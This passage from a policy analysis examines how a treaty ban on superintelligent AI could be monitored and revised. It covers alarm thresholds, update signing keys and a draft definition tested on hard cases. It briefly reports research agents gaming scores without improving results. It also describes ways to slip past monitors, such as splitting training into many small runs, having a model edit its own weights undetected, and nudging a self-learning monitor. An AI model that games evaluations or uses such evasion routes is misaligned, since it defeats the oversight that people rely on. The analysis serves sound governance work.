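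Misses are much harder to measure because there are few violations. If the monitor caught all ten prohibited runs in a year, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that it catches at least 74 percent of them (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that it misses fewer than 1 percent, it would have to catch 299 in a row, which would take 30 years at that rate. And nobody would know that the record was perfect, because a missed violation may never be discovered.

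Inspectors can stage violations to get more trials, but these only show how the monitor handles the violations that inspectors think of. They are still worth staging, because a monitor that never raises a false alarm may be failing to detect anything. In one faulty set-up, Kimpson's monitor raised no alarms on permitted work, but a check with known training showed that it flagged only 0.17 percent of that training.

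### When an alarm justifies action

An alarm that is true 1 percent of the time may still justify doing something. Let F be the cost of stopping a permitted run, M the cost of letting a prohibited one continue, and p the probability that this run is prohibited. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the cost arises only if the run was permitted. Letting it continue has an expected cost of p × M. Stopping is cheaper when

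p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

Pausing 2,000 H100s for three days costs about $288,000 in rent. If a missed violation would cost $1 billion, the pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of a violation is above 0.03 percent. When an alarm is true 0.98 percent of the time, the probability is well above that threshold, so the monitor should pause the run even though there is probably no violation. Deleting a finished model worth $100 million would require a probability of 9 percent, so the same alarm falls far short of justifying deletion.

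The p in this rule is the probability of a violation given the alarm, calculated with Bayes' rule, not the monitor's accuracy. An official who hears that a "99 percent accurate" monitor has flagged a company may think the company is almost certainly guilty, when the true probability is 1 percent.

The rule also determines how sensitive the monitor should be. Rahman and Tajdari's program estimates the probability that a run is training, and its users choose how high this must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which would lose customers by flagging legitimate work. Both would have to correct the program's probabilities for the base rate of training among the runs they monitor, because most of the runs it learned from were training.

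#### When a miss could mean extinction

The people who want this ban don't think a miss would cost $1 billion. Suppose it would kill everyone. American agencies typically value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $8 × 10¹⁶, and the threshold for a three-day pause becomes

288,000 ÷ (8 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹²

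or less than four in a trillion. In the opening example, a run that the monitor has *passed* still has about a one-in-a-million chance of being prohibited, because 0.1 of the 98,990 passed runs is a miss. The rule would therefore stop every run, flagged or not, and nobody would need a monitor.

Very few violations would lead to extinction, but nobody can measure the fraction to within a factor of ten, and an error that large can change which runs have to stop. If one missed violation in a million led to extinction, M would be $80 billion and the threshold would be 3.6 in a million. Flagged runs would have to stop, but runs that passed the monitor could continue. If the fraction were one in 100,000, the threshold would be 0.36 in a million, and all the runs that passed would have to stop too, halting the world's computing.

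Scher and colleagues defend acting on a 10 percent chance of extinction by pointing out that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere. That is a good argument for having a ban, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do when a particular run sets off an alarm. The 10 percent refers to the whole future of AI, while a flagged run in the example has a 1 percent chance of being prohibited and a far smaller chance of ending in disaster.

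### Smaller steps and second checks

The rule above considers only two options, stopping a run or ignoring it. In practice, officials can start with a cheap response, learn more, and go further only if their suspicion grows. The table applies the rule, assuming that a missed violation costs $1 billion. All the costs are invented except the cost of the pause.

| Response | Cost if the run is permitted | Probability of a violation needed |
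|---|---|---|
| Ask for the job's records | $1,000 | 0.0001% |
| Pause the run for three days | $288,000 | 0.03% |
| Delete the finished model | $100 million | 9% |
| Attack the data centre | $100 billion | 99% |

A pause is especially useful because it removes most of the immediate danger while inspectors investigate. Asking for records is less burdensome but lets the training run continue.

If countries stop trusting the monitor itself, Barnett suggests that they could show each other exactly what their chips are running and, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would provide a lot of assurance, but the country would lose all the economic benefit of running its existing models.

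Before an irreversible step such as deletion or an attack, inspectors should get a second opinion from a different kind of evidence. Suppose they apply another test that is right 99 percent of the time to all 1,009.8 flagged runs. It flags 9.8 of the 9.9 real violations and about 10 of the 999.9 false alarms, so almost half of the runs that both tests flag are violations. Among runs that a third such test also flags, 99 percent are violations. The extra tests miss some real violations, but the total missed rises only from 0.1 to 0.3 of a run.

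This works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A bulk inference job that resembles training in the building's power readings may also resemble it in readings from a probe on the chip. If half of the false alarms have a cause that also produces a false positive on the second test, 505 of them pass it instead of 10, and fewer than 2 percent of the confirmed alarms are true. A second power reading is therefore much less useful than evidence of another kind. Erben and colleagues list several ways to verify training compute, including comparing estimates made by different methods, monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. An engineer's report of a secret project is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a power reading.

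#### The danger of enforcement

Enforcement can also cause a catastrophe. If a government bombs a data centre in a nuclear-armed country because of a false alarm, the country may retaliate. Let w be the probability that wrongly attacking leads to a catastrophe and v the probability that a missed violation does. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and outweigh all other costs, their size cancels out of the rule:

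p > w ÷ (w + v)

So the possibility of extinction no longer makes every suspicion sufficient grounds for an attack. If w and v are both 1 in 1,000, an attack requires a 50 percent probability of a violation. If a missed violation is a hundred times as dangerous as a wrongful attack, the threshold is 1 percent, and a single alarm from the monitor in the example would almost meet it. Instead of weighing an infinite danger against a rental bill, supporters and opponents of military enforcement would be comparing two dangers, though they could still disagree about the ratio between them.

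Milder responses carry some of this risk too. A thousand wrongful pauses a year might persuade countries to leave the treaty. Barnett lists states' refusal of international verification as one way governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, so too many false alarms could lead to the unrestrained development that the monitor is meant to prevent.

### What nuclear inspectors aim for

The International Atomic Energy Agency has planned its inspections around numerical targets since the 1970s. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the agency's advisers identified four numbers it needed: the amount of material whose loss matters, the time within which inspectors should detect the loss, the probability of detection, and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 the advisers proposed values for all four, which the agency accepted as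 provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

Nuclear inspectors traditionally plan for a 90 to 95 percent probability of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and a false-alarm probability of at most 5 percent. That false-alarm limit is 500 times the 1 in 10,000 required of the AI monitor, but inspectors carry out far fewer tests. If they did 200 a year, a 5 percent rate would give ten false alarms, and they could deal with each by measuring again and questioning the operator. The same rate would give 5,000 false alarms on 100,000 training runs.

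The IAEA does not aim for near-certainty in every inspection. Its safeguards glossary describes an inspection of fresh reactor fuel with a 50 percent chance of detecting gross defects. Four independent inspections of that kind would have a 94 percent chance. The agency also expects the risk of early detection to deter governments from cheating, but concedes that this effect is essentially impossible to quantify. Repeated checks of moderate quality might also work for an AI ban if they can be completed before a prohibited run ends.

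Cochran considers timing the weakest part of the nuclear targets. The agency estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, yet it aims to detect the loss of such material within one month. Cochran argues that even a month leaves too little time for diplomacy to stop the bomb. Inspections were also less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked money and member countries resisted.

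An AI ban would face a similar deadline. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a monthly check might come only after the model had been finished and copied. If officials need three days to confirm an alarm and cut the power, the monitor has to raise it within nine days of the start of the run. A target for the monitor should therefore state the size of run it must detect and how many days it has to do so, along with the two error rates.

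## Who may change the definition after deployment

Drafters need a procedure that keeps the definition up to date without making it easy to weaken. Training methods keep improving, so a fixed compute ceiling would allow more capable models every year. But if one official could change the ceiling in an afternoon, it would be an obvious target for AI companies and for any government that thought it was losing a race.

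### Text, software and interpretation

Suppose a monitor enforces a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes 40 percent utilisation. It estimates that the customer who books 2,000 H100s for ten days will use 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and it passes the job. Legislators could make the same job illegal by lowering the ceiling to 5 × 10²³. A programmer could do it by changing the assumed utilisation to 60 percent, which raises the estimate to slightly more than 10²⁴. An official could do it by ruling that the job continues the customer's previous run, so that the two totals are added together.

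Only the lower ceiling changes the wording of the law, so only that change is likely to get a vote. The programmer's change could become policy without one, as happened in the benefits systems that Citron studied. One safeguard would be to run the old and new software on last year's jobs before every update. If any job's legal status changes, the update should go to whoever has authority over the legal text. Many bug fixes would need this review, but the people responsible for the law would know what they were approving.

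Under MIRI's draft, each member country sends a representative to the Research Controls division, which may "interpret and clarify" the categories of restricted research and may also modify them. Modifications have to follow the agreement's general procedure for changes, so the division could try to avoid it by calling a modification an interpretation. The United States or China could presumably veto that interpretation, but only if they noticed it, and the draft doesn't require the division to publish its interpretations.

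### MIRI's procedure

The draft by Scher and colleagues has two governing bodies. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy, and the technical body runs the monitoring. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall that person early. A limit changes as follows:

1. The technical body tests models that developers have trained within the limits. The results show whether a limit has become too loose.
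2. The Director-General proposes a new limit, which either Council member can veto.
3. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can act at once. This power covers the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research.
4. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless both Council members approve it.

Changing the agreement's purposes or its governing bodies requires a formal amendment. The Council must send the proposal and its reasons to every member country, but only the Council votes. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

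An ordinary change apparently stands unless somebody vetoes it, while an emergency change ends unless both countries approve it. A government too distracted to respond would therefore let ordinary changes stand and cause emergency changes to end.

#### An urgent tightening

Suppose a researcher publishes a method that trains the same model with a tenth of the computation. The Director-General immediately lowers the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold above which a run needs inspectors' approval from 10²² to 10²¹. Thirty days later, the United States wants to keep both changes, but China thinks the method is overrated and refuses, so both limits return to their old values.

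Inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10²² FLOP, so American inspectors could refuse every run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and keep the lower ceiling in force by themselves. But runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so the United States cannot block them. With the new method, 10²² FLOP is worth 10²³ FLOP of the old kind of training. The deadlock therefore does more damage at the lower limit than at the ceiling.

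#### A contested loosening

Suppose American companies announce a way to make powerful models safe, and the United States proposes raising the ceiling to 10²⁵ FLOP. If China refuses, the ceiling stays where it is.

In both cases, deadlock preserves the limit that was in force before the dispute. But if methods improve threefold a year, two years of deadlock make a fixed ceiling nine times looser in practice.

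Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That is true if only one of the two governments feels the pressure. If both want stronger models, perhaps because a third country is catching up, they can agree to raise the limits, and no other country has a vote.

The Director-General could also use the emergency power to loosen a limit, because the draft doesn't restrict it to tightening. They might argue that a country outside the agreement was close to superintelligence and that the members needed a powerful model to defend themselves. In the thirty days before the change lapsed, 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the resulting model would still exist afterwards. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run, but limiting the emergency power to tightening would be safer.

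#### The earlier fifteen-member council

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made deadlock much less likely. Its council consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. If they couldn't agree on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide, so an emergency tightening could stand despite a Chinese or American objection.

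The same majority could also raise the ceiling over both countries' objections, and neither would be likely to accept that. Exempting a single medical model from the ceiling required a two-thirds majority, so exempting one harmless project would have been harder than raising the ceiling for everyone. The two vetoes in the later draft fix this, but they make it much harder to keep an emergency tightening in place.

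### How other definitions change

#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Article XV sets out a slow procedure for changing the main text and a faster one for technical annexes, including the lists of chemicals. Amending the main text takes a special conference, a majority of all member countries with none voting against, and ratification by every country that voted in favour.

Any member country can propose a change to the lists. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the OPCW's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If no country objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the countries are notified. If any country objects, the proposal goes to a conference of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds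 vote if consensus fails, so one country can delay a change but not block it.

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the lists stayed the same from 1997 until June 2020. Published accounts had long alleged that Soviet scientists had studied Novichok agents, but the OPCW took up the issue only after the 2018 attack in Salisbury. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals on 16 October 2018. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the Council recommended the change exactly 90 days later and that one country then objected.

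At its November 2019 session, the conference adopted both this proposal and a separate Russian one by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). According to Costanzi Research, the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal. Without the objection, the process could have taken about 360 days.

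If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, a compute ceiling becomes about six times looser in 600 days. A delay of that length in updating the list was more tolerable for chemical weapons, because the convention also bans them by purpose, and that broader ban already covered Novichok. A monitor that checks only numbers has no broader ban to apply. Kelle stresses the limits of relying on lists and recommends that governments reaffirm and clarify the convention's ban based on purpose.

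#### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by itself, through a delegated act. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can also take the power away from the Commission.

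This is much faster than passing a new law, and elected politicians can still stop it. But the Commission has no deadline to act, and Bertuzzi reported no commitment to update the threshold. A ban that relied on a similar power should require a decision at fixed intervals, even if the decision is to keep the threshold unchanged.

#### Emergency drug scheduling

American law lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), under authority delegated by the Attorney General, temporarily ban an unlisted drug when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA must publish a notice at least 30 days before imposing the ban. The ban lasts two years and can be extended by one year if the process for a permanent ban has begun. The DEA can use this power to add a drug to the strictest list but not to remove one.

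The notice period can be an effective check. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that many people use for pain, but withdrew the plan in October after public protests.

Expiry dates have been a weaker check. The 2018 ban on chemical relatives of fentanyl began as a temporary order due to end in 2020, but Congress kept extending it and then made it permanent. Politicians rarely want to be responsible for letting a ban on a dangerous drug lapse, and they might feel the same about a limit on AI.

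#### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI panel

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft is a rare case in which large sums depended on a definition of AGI. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison also cites a 2024 report in The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, the test was instead whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

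In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and, unless 2030 came first, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods (Microsoft, 2025). But the panel could rule only after OpenAI had declared AGI. A developer under a ban would have a strong incentive not to declare it, so inspectors or other governments would also need the power to call a panel.

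The arrangement seems to have lasted six months. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause is dead. The companies had replaced a disputed definition with dates and a sum of money, which made sense for a contract. A ban can't do the same, because a date doesn't indicate whether a system is dangerous. The case also shows that an independent panel offers little protection if the parties it judges can abolish it.

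| Procedure | Speed | Who decides | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's emergency change | Immediate | Director-General | Lapses after 30 days unless both Council members approve |
| Lists of chemical weapons | About 360 days; 600 for Novichok | All member countries | One objection forces a conference |
| EU compute threshold | Three to six months after the Commission acts | European Commission | Parliament or Council can object |
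| Emergency drug ban | At least 30 days after notice | DEA | Lapses after two or three years |
| OpenAI–Microsoft panel | No published deadline | OpenAI declares, experts verify | None once both companies agreed to change the contract |

### Updating the monitor

When the legal definition changes, the monitors keep enforcing the old one until somebody installs new software at each data centre. To prevent tampering, a monitor should accept an update only if it carries a digital signature, a code that can be produced only with a secret key. Whoever controls the key can therefore change the definition the monitors enforce, whatever the law requires.

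#### Who holds the keys

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that any given keyholder refuses to sign a good update or can't be reached, and a 5 percent chance that somebody steals the key or forces its holder to sign a bad one. If the keyholders are independent, the number of signatures required has a large effect:

| Signatures required | Chance that a good update fails | Chance that an attacker can sign a bad one |
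|---|---|---|
| One of two | 1% | 9.8% |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.25% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring both American and Chinese signatures would match MIRI's Council, but either country could block even a repair to a security flaw. Requiring three of five signatures is better, because approving a change would take three keyholders instead of two, and blocking one would take three instead of one. This advantage would shrink or disappear if some of the keyholders took orders from the same government. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, already uses a similar arrangement, in which at least three of seven trusted people at a site are needed to unlock the main signing key. In February 2020 it had to postpone a signing ceremony because a safe wouldn't open, so a monitor's keys should be kept in more than one place.

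#### Whether the monitor may reinterpret its own rule

A monitor that uses a language model will encounter cases its designers didn't foresee. Suppose developers begin submitting agents that improve by saving notes to themselves, and the first hundred are harmless. If the monitor learns from its own decisions, it may start classifying all such agents as outside the definition. A developer could exploit this by submitting a series of harmless jobs, each slightly closer to prohibited work than the last.

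The monitor could safely propose a new interpretation. It could collect the doubtful cases, draft a ruling and list the past jobs that would have been decided differently under it. People should decide whether to adopt the ruling, and publish it before it takes effect so that developers have notice. While they decide, the monitor could pause the most worrying jobs for a few days. Reviewers might approve whatever the monitor drafted, so someone should be assigned to argue against each draft.

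Replacing the monitor's language model with a newer version can also unintentionally change how the monitor interprets the law. The law should therefore specify the exact version by its digital fingerprint and treat a replacement as a change to the definition.

#### Testing an update

Engineers can run a new version of the software alongside the old one without letting it stop any jobs. If the two versions disagree on 60 of 8,000 jobs, inspectors can investigate just those 60. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so inspectors should also stage some violations. American and Chinese engineers could each build the software from the published code and check that the results have the same fingerprint. The new version should then go to a few data centres before the rest.

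In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped that last step and sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. The update contained new data for existing software, not new program code, and a bug in CrowdStrike's checking program had let it through.

In an emergency, there is no time for weeks of tests before tightening a limit. The monitor should therefore store its limits separately from its code, so that the Director-General can change a number without changing the program. The software should still reject obvious errors, such as a blank or zero ceiling.

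#### If the authority collapses or somebody seizes it

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date, but a member can withdraw with 12 months' notice. The withdrawing country must then give up or disable its large AI clusters under supervision. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention mutual kill switches, which would let the United States and China each permanently shut off the other's clusters. They also mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. The draft includes neither, but it allows for a mechanism that would let the Council disable chips remotely.

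Designers also have to choose what the monitor does if valid instructions stop arriving. If it switches off, anyone who wants to escape the ban has a reason to destroy the Council. If it keeps applying the last rule, that rule slowly goes out of date. If it shuts down every chip, a political quarrel could stop hospitals and banks from using AI, and each government could threaten the other with a shutdown.

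The best default is probably to keep existing models running but block large training runs, for example by restricting the connections between chips. This default would also help if somebody seized the Council, as long as the remaining keyholders could trigger it by refusing to renew the authority's signature.

A government that physically controls the chips could eventually get around all of this. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and they cite an estimate that more secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. After a collapse, the default would mainly give other countries time to respond.

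### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

Many supporters of a ban would want limits to be easier to lower than to raise. Lowering a limit by mistake delays useful work, but the authorities can reverse it. If they raise a limit by mistake, somebody may train a dangerous model and copy it before anyone notices. Better training methods also allow more capable models under the same limit, so a procedure that makes raising and lowering it equally easy will tend to leave it too high.

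The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how a veto can favour strictness. The UN Security Council suspended its sanctions on Iran, but any participant in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously violating it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned. A similar rule in MIRI's draft would keep an emergency tightening in force after 30 days unless both the United States and China voted to end it.

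Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each increase. Whoever wants to raise the limit would bear the burden of proof. But the labs would be setting limits on their own products, and OpenAI and Microsoft have already shown how easily companies can rewrite a definition when they all want to.

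The best objection is that limits would only fall. Five emergency changes that each halved the ceiling would reduce it from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² FLOP, even if every scare turned out to be false. Tightening can also serve private interests, since a company with an exempt model would benefit if its rivals couldn't train new ones. Countries that lost too much might leave or refuse to comply. Russia, China and Iran rejected the return of UN sanctions in 2025 as legally invalid.

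A compromise would let the Director-General tighten a limit alone, by at most a factor of ten in any year, but would require a wider group of countries to confirm the change within six months. Loosening a limit might require signatures from four of five keyholders as well as a favourable vote. Based on the earlier figures, an honest loosening would fail about 8 percent of the time because too few keyholders signed, which seems acceptable. The monitor could enforce these separate rules for numerical limits, because it can check whether a new ceiling is lower than the old one. It couldn't do so for most changes to its code, which may tighten the rule for some developers and loosen it for others.

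### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces politicians to reconsider a rule that may no longer make sense. It also makes an emergency power easier to accept, because opponents know they won't have to win a vote to end it. A ban on superintelligence would restrict science for years because of a danger nobody has observed, so it's reasonable to make its supporters justify it regularly.

The objection to a fixed end date is that inaction could end the ban at the worst moment. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The ban expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, though nobody had shown that the reasons for it had gone away. If a ban on superintelligence had a known end date, companies could stockpile chips in advance and start enormous training runs as soon as it expired. Scher and colleagues would instead lift restrictions when conditions are met, such as a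 years-long record of solving AI safety problems.

Drafters could set an expiry date for the ban's numerical limits but not for the ban itself. For example, each compute ceiling could last a year and then fall automatically to a third of its value unless the Council chose another number. Anyone who wanted a higher ceiling would have to bring evidence and negotiate. If the Council deadlocked, the automatic cut would roughly offset a threefold yearly improvement in methods. If the cuts proved too strict, the developers they harmed would have a strong reason to complain.

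### Appeals to outsiders

Under MIRI's draft, one country can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council decides. The Council also controls the limits and oversees the technical body, so it may be judging its own mistakes. A laboratory whose training run the monitor has stopped can't raise a concern itself.

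An outside judge or panel could hear the laboratory directly and would have less reason to defend the monitor. One objection is that outsiders would be slow and might not understand the evidence. Governments would hesitate to show them secret intelligence or a dangerous training method. If judges could suspend a limit while they considered a case, a developer might finish a forbidden run before losing the appeal.

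In 2009, the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson as a partial remedy after European courts objected that people on the UN's list of suspected Al-Qaida and Islamic State associates had no fair way to challenge their listing. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. The sanctions remain in force in the meantime.

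An appeal under an AI ban could work the same way with a much shorter deadline. The run would stay paused while a reviewer with security clearance examined the evidence, perhaps for ten days. If the reviewer found an error, the run would resume unless both Council members disagreed. The reviewer should be able to correct a measurement or an interpretation in a particular case, but not raise the limit. A weather laboratory could then get a wrong estimate corrected quickly, while a company that thought the limit was too low would have to persuade the people with authority to change it.

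## A draft definition tested on hard cases

The clauses of a ban affect one another, so their faults are easiest to find by writing a complete set and testing it on projects that are hard to classify. The draft below is an exercise, and no government or campaign has proposed it. Most of its numbers come from the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

1. Compute: A training run may not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP if it starts from a model older than the ban. A training run is any computation that changes a model's parameters, plus any that generates its training data.
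2. Methods: A run above 10²² FLOP needs inspectors' approval and may use only methods on a published list.
3. Capability: Inspectors test the finished model from every run above 10²² FLOP. Nobody may use a model that breaks into the official test network or completes the official AI research tasks without human help.
4. Exemptions: Reviewers may approve a named project above the limits in clauses 1 and 2 before it starts. The approval lapses if the data or the use changes, and the model then counts as prohibited.
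5. First response: When the monitor detects a breach, it saves a copy of the work and pauses the job for three days. Only a person can extend the pause or order anything harsher.
6. Revision: The compute limits fall to a third every year unless the governing council votes for other numbers.

### Six cases

#### Reinforcement learning on an open model

A company downloads DeepSeek-V3 and uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning to make it better at mathematics and programming. Clause 1 applies because the model predates the ban. On 2,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, the full run would take about three days, but it would exceed the limit after 35 hours and the monitor would pause it.

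That is probably the right result. The run adds only 6 percent to the computation used in DeepSeek-V3's original training, but the gain could be disproportionately large. Ruiloba Portilla notes that on some science and mathematics tests, reasoning models do as well as ordinary models of similar scale trained with ten times as much computation.

Without the definition's words about generated data, the monitor could count only the computation used for learning. If generating the model's attempts took three quarters of the total, the monitor would record 5 × 10²² FLOP and let the run finish.

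#### Agents that improve their own tools

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the program that determines how an AI research agent searches for solutions and what it keeps in memory. The underlying language models stayed the same. In eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, each of which raised the agent's score on data the agent couldn't see. On four benchmarks not used to choose the rewrites, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years.

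No clause applies here, because clauses 1 and 2 cover only changes to parameters and clause 3 tests only newly trained models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes improving a model's parameters from improving its "scaffolding", meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The draft regulates only the parameters. Scher and colleagues' list of approved methods has the same limit, because their definition of a method excludes prompting. However, they want to restrict research on inference algorithms and have inspectors watch for new prompting methods that make old models much better.

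Allowing AIDE² itself was probably harmless. Srikanth and colleagues couldn't show that a rewritten agent was better than the human-made one at producing further rewrites, so they have no evidence of a loop that speeds up. The rewritten agents also cheated less on a separate set of chip-programming tasks, where the rate at which agents raised their visible score without improving the result fell from 55 to 32 percent.

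*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further and let agents edit the procedure that produces the edits. Procedures that developed on two kinds of task also worked on a third, although Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement. But the draft definition would allow a system that did accelerate, so this case counts as a miss.

Agents can change a model's parameters without doing anything that looks like training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model with 27 billion parameters set new values for its own parameters while software blocked gradient calculations. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. The original model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, and fixing that fault probably accounts for some of the gain.

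Clause 1 counts this as a training run, but the sessions behind the largest gains took only a few hours on one chip, less than a hundredth of the computation that needs approval. The model also ran only as it does when answering users, so instruments designed to detect training would probably miss the run.

#### Many small runs

Suppose a group trains 200 copies of a small model on different data, using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP for each, and then averages their parameters. The total is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but each run is below the level that needs approval, so no clause applies. This is a false negative, even if the merged model is weaker than one trained in a single run with the same total compute.

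Scher and colleagues' draft would make some versions of this illegal. It forbids owners of small clusters from networking them into a larger one or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. An inspector who found the group's plans could use those provisions, but an automated monitor might not detect the 200 jobs, and they would look ordinary if it did.

#### Program search on ordinary processors

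*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) presents FairlySymbolic, a system that solves the coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI tests without a neural network. It keeps a population of 40 small programs, scores each by how closely its output matches the examples, and mutates and recombines the better ones. Favole and colleagues extended it until it could handle nearly all of ConceptARC, a related set of 160 puzzles. Apart from their official contest entries, they ran it on one 36-thread Intel processor. A processor like that would need more than a century at full speed to perform 10²² floating-point operations, and much of the work in such a search isn't floating-point arithmetic.

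No clause of the draft definition covers FairlySymbolic. This is the right result because the system can only combine 55 kinds of action, such as recolouring or moving a shape, that its designers chose for this type of puzzle.

A more general search is harder to judge. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs and 65 basic mathematical operations, and its search rediscovered small neural networks trained with gradients. The search typically ran on 100 to 1,000 ordinary processor cores for five days. At 10,000 programs per second per core, 1,000 cores could try about 4 trillion programs in that time. The search needed to be fast because good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion, even for a trivial task.

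A search like this might find a training method that nobody has listed. Clause 2 would stop the first big run if the method needed a large computer, but otherwise nothing in the draft would prevent the method's use.

#### A recommender retrained every day

Companies that recommend videos or products have to update their models as customers and stock change. *MTGenRec* (2025), which describes the system the Chinese company Meituan uses to train its recommenders, cites work on continual learning for real-time recommendations and on a recommender with a trillion parameters. Some of these models now resemble language models. *OneLive* (2026), a paper on recommending live streams, describes a design that represents each item as a series of tokens and predicts the next item. A system called OneRec already uses this design in industry.

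Suppose a company has a video recommendation model that predates the ban and trains it with another 2 × 10²¹ FLOP each day. Each day's run is below 10²² FLOP, so no clause applies. That is the right result, because most of the training probably replaces outdated information about what people want to watch.

#### A driving model that learns to plan

Reviewers approve a driving model that takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on video and steering records. The company later trains it for another 5 × 10²¹ FLOP on delivery schedules, building plans and written instructions, so that it can plan almost any task a customer describes.

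The extra run is too small to need approval by itself, but clause 4 applies because the data and the use have both changed. The approval lapses, and the monitor pauses the job. This is the right result, since the company would otherwise have a general planner trained with twice the permitted computation. But the monitor would detect these changes only if the company had to keep the exempt model in a data centre where somebody checks the training data.

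The pause must not stop cars in traffic. Clause 5 should say that vehicles keep running the last approved version while people investigate the new one.

### Changing one clause at a time

The table shows the results of changing one clause and leaving the other five as written. "Stopped" and "Allowed" are correct results, and "Missed" and "False alarm" are errors. All the results depend on the monitor being able to see the work, which is an optimistic assumption for the small runs and the program search.

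| Version | Reinforcement learning | Agents' tools | Small runs | Program search | Recommender | Driving model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft as written | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |
| Clause 1 adds up all training behind a model | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Allowed | False alarm | Stopped |
| Clause 2 covers any automated search for better AI | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | False alarm | Allowed | Stopped |
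| Clause 3 tests whole systems in use | Stopped | Stopped if it passes the test | Stopped if it passes the test | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |
| Clause 4 exempts whole fields | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Allowed | Allowed | Missed |
| Clause 6 has cut the limits twice | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Allowed | False alarm | Stopped |

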